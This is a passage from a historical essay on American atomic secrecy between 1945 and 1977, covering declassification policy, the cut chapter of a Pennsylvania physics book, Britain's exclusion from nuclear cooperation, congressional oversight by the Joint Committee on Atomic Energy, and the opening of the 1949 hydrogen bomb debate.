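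The text of the Act is hard to reconcile with the National WWII Museum's claim that the scientists got the restrictions on sharing atomic knowledge relaxed. During the war, Groves could bind the people who worked for him to secrecy, but newspapers and journals had followed the censors' requests voluntarily. The civilian commissioners who replaced him could claim authority over information that had no connection to a government laboratory. The petitioners of October 1945 had complained that a commission could use secrecy to hide its decisions from critics, and the complaint applied to the new AEC as well. As a new check, the AEC had to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed", though the public had no such right.

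### Declassification in practice

The Army began releasing information before Congress passed the Act. The Smyth Report had shown the project's veterans what they could talk about, but scientists wanted to publish their papers and contractors wanted the Army to release their wartime reports. On 2 November 1945 Groves asked a committee under Richard Tolman, a physical chemist at Caltech, to propose a policy. The committee, which included Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey, submitted its first report in fifteen days.

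John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who reviewed papers on weapons, quoted the report at length in *Physics Today* in 1950. The committee doubted that concealing science could protect the country in the long run. It accepted that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought it would weaken the United States "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years. It favoured releasing information that outsiders already knew, that they could easily work out, or that would advance American science and technology. Reviewers had to weigh these benefits against any damage to the country's military or international position.

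The committee sorted the project's knowledge into three classes. It recommended immediate release for basic science, medical research, elementary reactor theory and the chemistry of fluorine, which industry badly wanted. The second class included the nuclear properties of certain isotopes, the operation of production plants and theories of weapon efficiency, and its release would depend on international events. The third class, which covered weapon design, production figures and the size of the stockpile, was to stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really diminished.

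Groves cleared the scheme with Truman, and his staff had the first four guides ready by the end of March 1946, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. A laboratory director would pick out a paper that seemed safe, a scientist called the Responsible Reviewer would check it against the guide, and a central office would release it. The guide was secret because a rival could have learned where to look from a precise list of forbidden topics, so outside authors could not look up the rules. The Tolman reports also stayed secret until the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*.

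Reviewers often faced questions that no guide could settle. Manley gives the example of a nuclear constant that everyone had known to within ten per cent before the war and that the project had measured to within two per cent. Reviewers had to decide whether the more precise figure should stay secret. Even a harmless measurement might show a rival what Los Alamos was interested in, because it came from there. The reviewers released about 500 documents by the end of 1946, but many outside scientists dismissed them as trivial.

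The AEC kept this system but loosened it slowly. Manley describes a "panicky attitude" after the war, when people wanted to hide anything remotely connected with the atom. The commission did not formally recognise until September 1948 that some research in its own laboratories could be open from the start. It declassified 1,250 papers in 1949, and 60 per cent of them did not go through the central office.

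Policy articles were much harder to get approved than technical papers, so the system was most restrictive on the questions voters had most reason to ask about. Manley described how an AEC scientist's general article on the bomb might go to the classification office, then a dozen or so staff offices, then the commissioners, the congressional committee, the military, the State Department and possibly the president. When McMahon himself proposed to discuss whether the government should release the size of the stockpile, a remark from the president quickly put a stop to it.

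### The "Philadelphia Story"

The nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who built on the Smyth Report in the autumn of 1945 had spent the war on radar and had never worked on the bomb. Led by William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics, they wanted to show that competent outsiders could work out what the government was trying to hide. They gave one another seminars on fission, reactors, plutonium chemistry and the bomb, using the report and the open prewar literature. None was an expert in the topic they presented. Early in 1946 they sent the results to the publisher McGraw-Hill as a book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*.

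McGraw-Hill's reviewers warned that parts of the book were probably secret. The Pennsylvania group called a press conference to denounce censorship, but then agreed to send the manuscript to the War Department. It was the first work from outside the project that the Army's declassification office had considered. The problem was chapter 11, on the bomb itself. Smyth had mentioned firing one piece of fissile material into another, but the group had also worked out the principle of implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, which Smyth had left out. Implosion stayed officially secret until 1951, and people inside the project avoided even the word.

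The chapter went to Manley and Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, for review. Bradbury saw that the Army could not point to the offending passage without confirming that it was correct. The Army could ask the authors to leave out all methods of assembly, but could hardly be more specific. He urged the War Department to say only that the book contained no project work.

Groves overruled this advice. In July 1946 the head of the declassification office, William Hutchinson, accused Stephens and a colleague of having seen secret reports, because they knew the rate of plutonium production and the word "implosion". Stephens replied that the rate had appeared in the *New York Times*, which quoted the physicist Niels Bohr, and that the word was in Webster's dictionary. Hutchinson offered a letter of approval if they removed the section, and said the War Department would otherwise send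 its objections to the publisher. The authors gave in, on condition that Groves state in writing that they were not under suspicion. He declined, saying he had never suggested they were.

No law had required them to cut anything, and Wellerstein infers that they could have published the whole book in early 1946 without penalty if they had not asked. Once the Act took effect, the original chapter was arguably Restricted Data, even though everything in it came from libraries and newspapers. In January 1947 William Parsons, the naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb, heard about the book from some of the university's physicists over drinks. He did not know that the authors had already agreed to the cut, and he warned that the commissioners might be liable if they allowed the chapter to be published. He suspected the group of testing its guesses on Los Alamos veterans, which he called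 "a most effective and unfair form of spying".

The AEC then wanted to recover every copy of the first draft. The authors had sent out 30 or 40, and the publisher had lost the list of recipients. An FBI agent suggested that Stephens reconstruct the list from memory. Stephens asked what would happen to the people on it, and asked the commission to state its exact objections. In February 1948 an official told him that the AEC could not approve the book in its current form because it did not seem to follow the agreement of July 1946.

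The book came out late that year with chapter 11 cut short, and hardly anyone noticed it. The deletion did little to protect the secret from the Soviet Union, whose agents at Los Alamos had passed on the implosion design in 1945, but it kept the idea from American readers and from countries without such agents. The AEC gradually adopted Bradbury's view, and by 1950 it refused to comment on general articles by people without access to secrets, in case its comments revealed something. It still claimed the right to control what they wrote. Late in 1948 it held a security hearing on Robert Vought, who had worked on the book as a graduate student. That work was one of the charges against him, and Stephens had to testify that the affair had been a fuss about nothing.

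## The exclusion of Britain and other allies, 1943–1958

The secrecy rules of 1946 applied to allied governments as well as to American authors, and Britain had the most to lose from them. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote the first detailed technical case that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb. The Maud Committee, a group of senior British scientists, turned the idea into a plan in July 1941. Churchill had accepted the plan by September, and Britain became the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, as Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

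Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to everyone else, and he did not want to depend even on a trusted neighbour. Within a year Britain could not find the steel or the skilled workers for a pilot plant, while the American programme was growing quickly. Groves persuaded Roosevelt to strictly limit what the British could see.

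### What Roosevelt promised

On 19 August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a secret agreement that let British scientists back into the American bomb project. Under the terms in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties. Because the United States was paying most of the cost, Churchill gave up any claim to commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work.

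American and British scientists who worked on the same part of the research could share everything. For large plants, the committee would approve only exchanges that helped finish the bomb as early as possible. The British were therefore entitled to know how Hanford ran only if that would speed up the work, and the rule gave them no right to such information after the war.

Roosevelt filled that gap at Hyde Park in September 1944, when he and Churchill initialled a short note, or aide-mémoire, promising "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, until both agreed to end it. According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the note. After his death, American officials had no authenticated copy, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask London for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill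 enclosed a photograph of the note that a trusted officer had flown out.

### How the exchange ended

In November 1945 Truman, Mackenzie King and Clement Attlee, the new British prime minister, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". They soon disagreed about what it meant. Arneson summarised the dispute for the State Department in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. American negotiators first drafted an agreement under which each country would receive the information its programme required. Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans wondered whether to help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. They also raised Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which requires members to register their treaties. A private atomic pact would have looked bad while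 Washington was promoting international control of atomic energy. In April 1946 the British offered to record the arrangement only in the committee's minutes. The Americans replied that they would have to report that too, and the talks stopped.

Attlee protested to Truman that Britain had voluntarily given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to help. He complained that the Americans cooperated readily on ore, which benefited them, but much less on information. Truman answered that he had taken the phrase to cover basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant handing over plant designs. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, reported hearing from Canadian diplomats that Attlee had also urged Prime Minister King to take a strong position on the wording.

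Britain had therefore failed to get the information it most wanted before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act that summer. The Act made the refusal much harder to reverse, because it banned exchanges of industrial information until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective safeguards against destructive use existed.

Congress apparently voted without knowing of either wartime promise. Six months later, in February 1947, Dean Acheson was still telling the Combined Policy Committee what the administration would do "if it became necessary" to tell congressional committees about the wartime arrangements, according to minutes published by the U.S. State Department. Donald Maclean, the Soviet agent at the British embassy, attended that meeting and signed the minutes, so Moscow could follow the dispute more easily than most senators could. A British member of Parliament had already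 given the House of Commons some details of the Quebec Agreement in October 1945, as he later recalled in the House (Hansard, 1951).

Telling Congress might not have saved Britain's access. By November 1947 two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, had known about the consent clause for some time. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Vandenberg was well satisfied with a plan to scrap it. But relations with the Soviet Union had worsened by then. If members had been shown Roosevelt's signature in the summer of 1946, they might have allowed an exception for wartime partners.

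### The British decision

British officials had been preparing to make plutonium since September 1945. On 8 January 1947 a small cabinet committee secretly decided to build a bomb, without the main economic ministers, who were the most likely to object. The sudden end of American wartime aid had left the country close to economic collapse.

Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that "we could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development". Brown also quotes his blunter demand for a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Bevin and his colleagues feared that Britain would lose its standing as a great power, and that the United States might withdraw from Europe as it had after the First World War. The American refusal to share information strengthened both fears. Parliament learned of the decision to build a bomb only in May 1948, so it had no more say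 than Congress had had in the Manhattan Project.

### Ore for information

Britain still had uranium to bargain with. Britain and the United States had divided newly available ore equally since July 1946, and Britain had built up a stockpile of about 3,200 tons that it could not yet use, while American plants were running short. At the November 1947 meeting, Vandenberg asked whether the United States could receive strategic materials in partial return for the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe. He said he would feel bound to propose conditions on aid to Britain if the administration did not get what it wanted on atomic energy.

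The British negotiators arrived with cabinet orders not to ship any of the uranium stockpile. Midway through the talks they went home to consult, and they returned ready to concede. Lovett (1948) described the outcome to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*. Under the modus vivendi (an informal, interim arrangement) of 7 January 1948, the United States received the Congo's entire output for two years, 250 tons already on their way to Britain, and access to most of the British stockpile. Britain also gave up its right to consent to the bomb's use. In exchange, the three governments would share information in nine agreed areas, so far as American law allowed. Lovett called these terms "heavily loaded in our favor" and expected the United States to learn more than it gave.

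The modus vivendi was legally a minute of the Combined Policy Committee, a device the Americans had rejected in April 1946. They no longer had to worry about how a private pact would look beside their plan for international control, which the Soviet Union had rejected, but their shortage of ore probably mattered more. Lovett pointed out that the arrangement needed no Senate vote. British legislators knew even less about it. In October 1949 a minister told the Commons that cooperation was "not regulated by formal agreements" (Hansard, 1949). More than four years later, Churchill had still not asked the other two governments for permission to publish the 1948 text (Hansard, 1954).

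Arneson conceded that in practice the United States shared less than Britain wanted. After the Soviet test of 1949 the British pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons, but the arrest of the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy in February 1950 ended those talks. By then the loss of the consent clause mattered more, because the United States had based bombers in Britain since 1948 without agreeing on any rule for their use. When Attlee went to Washington during the Korean War, Truman was willing to promise to obtain British consent before using the bomb, but Acheson, now secretary of state, stopped him.

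### The cost of doing the work twice

Britain exploded a plutonium bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952, nearly six years after deciding to build one. Hanford and Los Alamos together cost the United States some $470 million during the war, which gives a rough idea of what Britain spent to repeat the work. Britain's plutonium programme may well have cost less, because it was smaller and its scientists had come home from America knowing a good deal.

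Britain would have spent most of that money even without the cutoff. American drawings would mainly have saved it research, design and mistakes, and it would still have had to build the reactors and the chemical plant. All of Los Alamos's wartime work cost about $75 million, so the avoidable expense was probably in the tens of millions of dollars. Britain could have saved the whole sum only if the United States had supplied finished bombs. The delay was a greater loss than the money. A month after the British test, the United States set off a thermonuclear explosion, and Britain had to start catching up again.

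### The Windscale fire

The British plutonium came from two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, which started up in 1950 and 1951. Like Hanford's reactors, they used graphite, but they were cooled with air instead of river water. Neutrons knock the carbon atoms in graphite out of place, as the physicist Eugene Wigner had predicted during the wartime American project. The displaced atoms store energy, which can later escape suddenly as heat. To prevent this, Windscale's operators periodically warmed the graphite to release the energy in a controlled way. In October 1957 one of these operations went wrong, and the first reactor caught fire. It was the worst nuclear accident in British history. One estimate is that it would eventually cause about 100 deaths from cancer, though epidemiological studies suggest fewer.

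The United States had run large graphite reactors since 1944, but Truman had refused to share information about how such plants were designed and operated. British engineers therefore had to commit to a design with much less experience of how graphite behaves after years of neutron bombardment. Better information might have led them to a safer one.

The cutoff probably contributed to the risks in the reactor's design, but it explains the fire itself less well. It does not account for how the operators ran the reactor in October 1957. By then the British had known about the stored energy for years and had released it several times. They also had seven years' experience with their own reactors, which Hanford's operators could not have matched because theirs were water-cooled. The cabinet had approved a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and the demand for plutonium and other materials for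 it gave the managers a strong reason to keep ageing reactors running.

### The law changes, 1954 and 1958

By the early 1950s the American government had its own reasons to share more. A policy statement in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* recommended telling selected allies more once Congress had revised the law, on the grounds that allies who understood atomic weapons could plan their own defence, would be readier to stand by the United States in a crisis, and would go on helping it obtain uranium. The statement also predicted that allied support would give Washington more freedom to use the bomb.

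The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the government give allies information on the size, weight and effects of nuclear weapons, which they needed for planning and training, but not on how to design or make them. President Eisenhower wanted to share more, but Lewis Strauss, his adviser on atomic energy, was consistently less willing, and Britain gained little in practice.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, now prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower to suggest that the two countries pool their efforts. They met in Washington that autumn, and Eisenhower promised to encourage close collaboration among allied scientists. Britain tested a true thermonuclear design in November. The following summer Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs and materials with an ally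 that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. On 3 July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which covered nuclear materials and technology as well as information.

Britain thus recovered much of what Roosevelt had promised at Hyde Park, but not the right to consent to American use of the bomb. By then it had spent more than a decade showing that it could build nuclear weapons without American help. Some historians argue that the agreement made the British deterrent dependent on American technology and planning.

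### Exclusion and the spread of the bomb

Britain resolved to acquire a bomb in 1941, was preparing to make plutonium in September 1945, and had announced its reactors by the spring of 1946, all before Congress passed the McMahon Act. This sequence weakens the case that exclusion caused proliferation, which rests mainly on Britain and on Bevin's words about the American monopoly. Attlee wanted American information in order to build faster, and if Truman had given it to him, Britain would almost certainly have had a bomb before 1952.

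Exclusion could have caused the British bomb only if some offer would have persuaded Britain not to build its own, such as a guaranteed supply of American bombs and a say in their use. Some British leaders might have considered such an offer. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he thought Britain should have "the art rather than the article", meaning the knowledge of how to make bombs without a stock of them, until Cherwell talked him out of it. But the British case for a hydrogen bomb in 1954 rested partly on the wish to restrain the United States as well as deter the Soviet Union, and exchanging blueprints would not have removed that motive.

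France had even less reason to expect American help. Despite Joliot's early work on fission, it counted as a third party under the Quebec Agreement. The French government founded its own atomic energy commission in October 1945. The Suez crisis of 1956 gave it a motive for building a bomb beyond American secrecy, because the United States opposed the Anglo-French attack on Egypt and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hinted at nuclear retaliation against both countries. The 1958 amendment offered France nothing until it had made substantial progress towards its own bomb, even though the United States hoped to limit the number of nuclear powers. France tested a bomb in the Sahara in February 1960.

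The Act of 1946 excluded Canada on the same terms as Britain, yet Canada never built a bomb, which is hard to explain if exclusion drove allies to build their own. Canada had its own uranium, a wartime reactor laboratory and a seat on the Combined Policy Committee. Its diplomats sat with the British during the talks of 1947, but Lovett told Congress that they had quietly spoken up for the American side in London. Canada went on to build reactors and sell uranium to the United States.

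## Congressional oversight by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977

Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to oversee the AEC. Its eighteen members heard atomic secrets on behalf of some 510 colleagues who could not. Robert Lovett, for example, explained the 1948 bargain with Britain to the committee. Legislators usually learn what an agency is doing wrong from newspapers, unhappy contractors and witnesses at public hearings, but the rules on Restricted Data closed off most of these sources. The Congressional Research Service's 2004 study of the committee, *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, quotes Representative Clare Boothe Luce on the mood in the House. She said many members disliked the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" of the five commissioners but feared for the country's safety without them. A small committee that could see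 the secrets let Congress grant the powers and still monitor how the commissioners used them.

Congress had done something similar during the war, when a few committee chairmen approved the Manhattan Project's funding and kept it secret. The lawyer Harold Green and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal, who studied the committee in 1961, thought this experience might have influenced the drafters of the Act (Green and Rosenthal 1963, *Government of the atom*).

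### What the committee could do

The committee had nine members from each house, with no more than five in each house's group from the same party. It handled every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy, and it is the only permanent joint committee of modern times to have had the power to write legislation. It had the right to be kept "fully and currently informed" of the AEC's work and could borrow staff from the agencies it supervised. It also averaged about twenty staff of its own, who were cleared to see secrets, while most standing committees were limited by Congress in 1946 to four professionals and six clerks.

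Normally a House committee and a Senate committee write separate versions of a bill, and a conference of members from both houses settles the differences. The Joint Committee sent the same text to both houses, so there was usually nothing to settle. Only four of the AEC's annual authorisation bills needed a conference, and the Joint Committee's members served on those conferences.

Congress enlarged these powers over time. From 1951 the AEC had to put any plan to share restricted data with another country before the committee for thirty days, which gave members a chance to block it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed as well, and allowed the committee to classify its own papers. The act also gave the committee a regular say over spending. Until then the AEC had standing permission for its programmes and needed Congress only for the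 money, which the appropriations committees controlled. After 1954 the AEC needed a new law, written by the Joint Committee, before it could build anything, and from 1963 it needed one for all its activities.

### The number of bombs

The committee made little use of its position at first. On 31 January 1949 Brien McMahon, who had just become chairman again, told the Economic Club of Detroit that he did not know how many atomic bombs the country had or how fast it was making them. He had not decided whether the public should know, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). McMahon had sat on the committee since its creation, and the law he had largely written entitled him to ask. Members had apparently chosen not to, probably so that nobody could accuse them of leaking the figure. But without the figure they could hardly judge whether the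 AEC was doing its most important job well.

By 1951 the committee's members wanted figures on the nuclear stockpile but could not get them. A review of Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes a closed meeting that May. George Marshall, the secretary of defense, had refused to tell the committee how many weapons there were, of what kinds and where, because he thought doing so would endanger a country at war. Members resolved to ask him again. They also worried about their own vault in the Capitol, which a single policeman guarded at night, but they balked at paying $50,000 for the ten guards the staff director proposed. Marshall could refuse the committee more easily than the AEC could have, because the duty to keep it informed did not yet cover his department.

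### The investigation of 1949

Bourke Hickenlooper, the Iowa Republican who had chaired the committee in 1947 and 1948, lost the post when the Democrats regained Congress. In 1949 he accused David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, of "incredible mismanagement". Hickenlooper had been Lilienthal's chief overseer for most of the period he was complaining about. The committee held hearings before newsreel and television cameras. TIME reported that Hickenlooper's colleagues kept out of the way while he struggled to explain the charge, and that he began to look like the man on trial.

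After four months the committee cleared Lilienthal. According to TIME, its ten Democrats praised the AEC for balancing secrecy and progress well, and six of the eight Republicans voted against the report. The Democrats also congratulated the AEC on how far it had come since 1947, when the stockpile had been close to "complete inadequacy". Voters could not check this claim, and the Democrats may not have been able to check it well either, since in January their chairman had not known how many bombs there were. Access to secrets had not made members less partisan. The next year, TIME reported, Hickenlooper threatened to hold up the renomination of Sumner Pike, the last of the original commissioners.

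### Asking for more than the president wanted

According to Green and Rosenthal, the committee turned from passive to assertive in late 1949, just after the first Soviet atomic test. Its leaders lobbied for the hydrogen bomb that winter and then urged a cautious AEC to expand. To check that allies could not hold the president back, McMahon asked the secretary of state in March 1951, in *The Chairman of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon)*, whether any promise to another country might delay the use of atomic weapons once the president had decided on it. The committee also supported the nuclear submarine *Nautilus* against hostile admirals, and from 1955 it tried to speed up construction of nuclear power stations.

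The House Appropriations Committee was the AEC's most persistent critic in Congress, and the Joint Committee usually defended the agency against it. In one budget dispute, the Joint Committee had to keep the Senate in session until dawn to get a compromise the AEC could accept. It also ignored presidents' spending ceilings. According to the Congressional Research Service, from 1957 it used its authorisation bills to start projects that the executive opposed.

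Plutonium was one of the Joint Committee's long-standing interests. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, lists the results in a paper of about 1960 (Ramey, *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*). Congress authorised $3 million to design a new production reactor in the bill for fiscal year 1958, and $145 million to build one at Hanford in the next year's bill. Such a committee could find out whether the AEC was wasting money on a reactor, but it was less likely to ask whether the country needed the plutonium.

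### What officials did not tell the committee

Lewis Strauss chaired the AEC from 1953 to 1958 while also advising Eisenhower. He withheld some information from the committee, saying he owed the president confidential advice. Senator Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat, fought him over this for years, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. The committee accepted his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured members that he shared their view of how to run the AEC. McCone kept his word, even when that meant opposing Eisenhower's budget policy.

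The Defense Department was harder to supervise than the AEC. In 1958, when Congress allowed closer atomic cooperation with allies, committee members assured their colleagues that American forces would keep custody of the warheads. The United States then fitted its warheads to Thor and Jupiter missiles that belonged to allied countries. A launch required two keys, one held by Americans. Ramey complained that nobody had officially told the committee about this system until it asked. In his view, the arrangement gave the United States joint custody at most, which was less than members had promised the House.

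Newspapers began to publish details of the two-key system while it was still officially secret, apparently from sources in the executive branch. Reporters toured a Thor base in England and published photographs of it. The committee's members, who had tried to follow the secrecy rules, could say less in public than the newspapers were printing. They sometimes got a document released, as with a Defense Department report on fallout in 1959, but only after long argument with the officials who had classified it.

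Officials also gave the committee false information. At a closed hearing in May 1973, Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, recalled that officials had assured members a couple of years earlier that coded locks protected American nuclear weapons all over the world. Members later learned that this was wrong (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology*, 1973). They depended much more on the officials they supervised than members of an ordinary committee, who might have learned the truth from a journalist or a retired officer.

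### A check on the executive, or a partner

Green and Rosenthal judged that the committee was probably the most powerful in the history of Congress. In passages the Congressional Research Service quotes, they credit it with unprecedented inroads into executive privilege, the president's claim to keep his officials' advice confidential. Its members insisted on seeing information while decisions were still pending, so they could change them instead of criticising them afterwards. Green and Rosenthal thought that with ordinary committees, Congress would almost certainly have spent much less on atomic energy, and that American technology would have been considerably less advanced.

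The same two scholars supply much of the case against the committee. Few other members of Congress knew much about atomic energy, and the committee held most of the information. It gave the House and the Senate one bill when they would normally have had a choice, and it settled many important questions in private negotiation with the executive. When its members agreed among themselves, Congress almost always followed them. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican on the committee, said in 1960 that he sometimes could not tell which decisions were the committee's and which were the AEC's. *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, published in the trade magazine POWER, calls this blurring of authority a major mistake. People also moved from one body to the other, as Ramey did when he became an AEC commissioner in 1962.

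Symington's career shows how little senators outside the Joint Committee could learn about nuclear weapons. He had served on the Armed Services Committee for some 18 years and chaired a Foreign Relations subcommittee, but the military refused to tell that subcommittee where American atomic weapons were stationed abroad. He joined the Joint Committee in 1971 to find out. At an April 1973 hearing, also published in the Joint Committee's *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973), he said he had learned more about American strength in Europe on a six-day trip with the committee than in all his years on Armed Services. The Joint Committee's rules kept members of the armed services committees out of its closed hearings. Symington believed this had cost taxpayers at least "quite a few billion dollars". He gave no calculation, but senators could not sensibly decide how many bombers and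 missiles to buy without knowing what warheads the country already had.

The committee was praised and criticised for largely the same reason. Nobody else in Congress knew enough to contradict it, so it could stand up to presidents, but nobody could correct it either. It was also strong because presidents were unable or unwilling to push back, as the political scientist H. L. Nieburg argued in 1962. Dixie Lee Ray, who became the AEC's chairman in 1973, pushed back by reorganising her staff without the committee's approval. Its members disagreed about how to respond, and she got her way.

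### The AEC's two jobs and the end of the committee

After 1954 the AEC had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. Walker (1997), in his history of early nuclear regulation, describes it as the agency mainly responsible until 1975 for protecting the public from the hazards of civilian nuclear energy. The commissioners who wanted companies to build reactors also decided whether those reactors were safe, and a strict decision could set back the industry they were trying to create. The Joint Committee did not correct this bias, because its members wanted reactors even more than the commissioners did.

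During the 1960s a growing number of critics argued that the AEC's safety rules were too weak. They had more success in court than in the committee. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of opponents of the Calvert Cliffs power station in Maryland, finding that the AEC had not properly applied the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to weigh environmental damage before they act. The judges could decide such a case because most information about civilian reactors was open by then, whereas a case about bomb production would have been much harder for them.

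In the autumn of 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that divided the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing power stations, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons production. The House also gave its Interior Committee the right to review civilian nuclear energy, which ended the Joint Committee's monopoly on the subject. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". By then the committee's members were divided over whether it should deal with other kinds of energy.

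House Democrats stripped the committee of its powers in January 1977, and Congress abolished it on 5 August. Newspapers reported that liberals wanted to slow the growth of nuclear power and worried about radioactive waste and the spread of weapons to more countries. Symington's complaint that the committee had kept Congress ignorant of the US arsenal seems to have had little influence.

### A model for overseeing other secret agencies

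In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and suggested replacing it with a joint committee like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the House and Senate intelligence committees had had the same right to be kept "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s. That right alone had evidently not been enough. The Joint Committee had also controlled legislation and, later, spending, and it could delay some executive decisions under procedures that the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1983. Other members of Congress had mostly been content to leave a difficult technical subject to the committee, but they were much less likely to do so with intelligence and terrorism. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

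Overseers with security clearances face a more basic problem that more power would not solve. A legislator who loses an argument with an agency can usually take it to the voters, but one who knows the facts only from secret briefings cannot tell voters what is wrong. Members can still correct an agency in private, as the committee often did. But on questions such as how many weapons a country should have, the public cannot tell whether good arguments persuaded its representatives or whether they simply came to share the agency's outlook.

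Symington wanted to publish all the testimony from his 1973 hearings except what would help an enemy. AEC officials reviewed the transcript first, and the printed version has the word "deleted" where a general had told the senators the total number of American nuclear weapons. The government first officially revealed the then-current size of the arsenal on 3 May 2010.

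## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–1950

The hydrogen bomb, known inside the government as the "Super", was the first issue on which the Joint Committee pushed a president hard. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. Its main fuel is deuterium, a form of hydrogen that industry can separate from ordinary water, and the fusion needs the heat of a fission bomb to start. Critical mass limits how much fissile material a fission bomb can hold, but deuterium has no critical mass, so designers can keep adding it until the bomb is too big to deliver.

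On 5 October 1949, less than two weeks after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, proposed an all-out effort to build the Super. According to TIME's *The Atom*, an account friendly to him, he also urged his colleagues to consult the General Advisory Committee, the AEC's panel of senior scientists, which Oppenheimer chaired.

The only people with a say in what followed were the commissioners, the eight advisers who attended the panel's meeting, the Joint Committee, the military chiefs, and some officials and scientists close to them. The physicist Herbert York, who later ran a weapons laboratory, calls their deliberations a "secret debate" within the government (York, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*). Many more people knew such a bomb might be possible. Physicists had been making calculations about it since 1942, and some of the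 ideas were already in print.

### The advisers' report

The panel met on 29 and 30 October. Its report recommended that the AEC study ways of producing more fissile material and put more effort into battlefield atomic weapons (General Advisory Committee, 1949). But none of the eight members would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super.

Some of the advisers' reasons were technical. The bomb would almost certainly need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen made in reactors, and making it would use reactor capacity that could have produced plutonium. The only way to find out whether a design worked was to build and explode it. The advisers still thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years.

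They doubted that the result would have much military value. A Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs but destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. Blast spreads through a volume while a city lies on a surface, so the destroyed area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy, and a thousandfold increase in energy destroys only a hundred times the area. Many small bombs can therefore destroy more ground than one large bomb with the same total energy.

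Their main objection was moral. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed a majority annex, which warned that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They argued that America's stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviet Union built a Super and used it. They also argued that by holding back, the United States could set an example and put some limit on "the totality of war".

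Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, a Columbia physicist, used stronger language in a minority annex, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their proposal was more cautious than the majority's, which was to renounce the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. Fermi and Rabi wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the Super. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect another country's preparations once they reached the stage of a test.

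### The case for building it

The commissioners sent Truman their views on 9 November, in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against development. Lilienthal thought Americans already relied too much on atomic weapons as a cheap answer to their military problems. Strauss and Gordon Dean disagreed, and Dean warned that renouncing the Super would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. But both men wanted Truman to use the possibility of the bomb to reopen arms control talks with Moscow through secret channels, and to build it only if that failed or could not be done soon.

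In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949), sent on 25 November, Strauss no longer mentioned such an approach. He wrote that the United States must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy", and that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the bomb on moral grounds. He also pointed out that in June 1945 a panel including some of the current advisers had recommended work on the same reactions. By York's account, his allies included Edward Teller, who had argued for the Super since the early 1940s; the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez; and William Borden, who directed the Joint Committee's staff.

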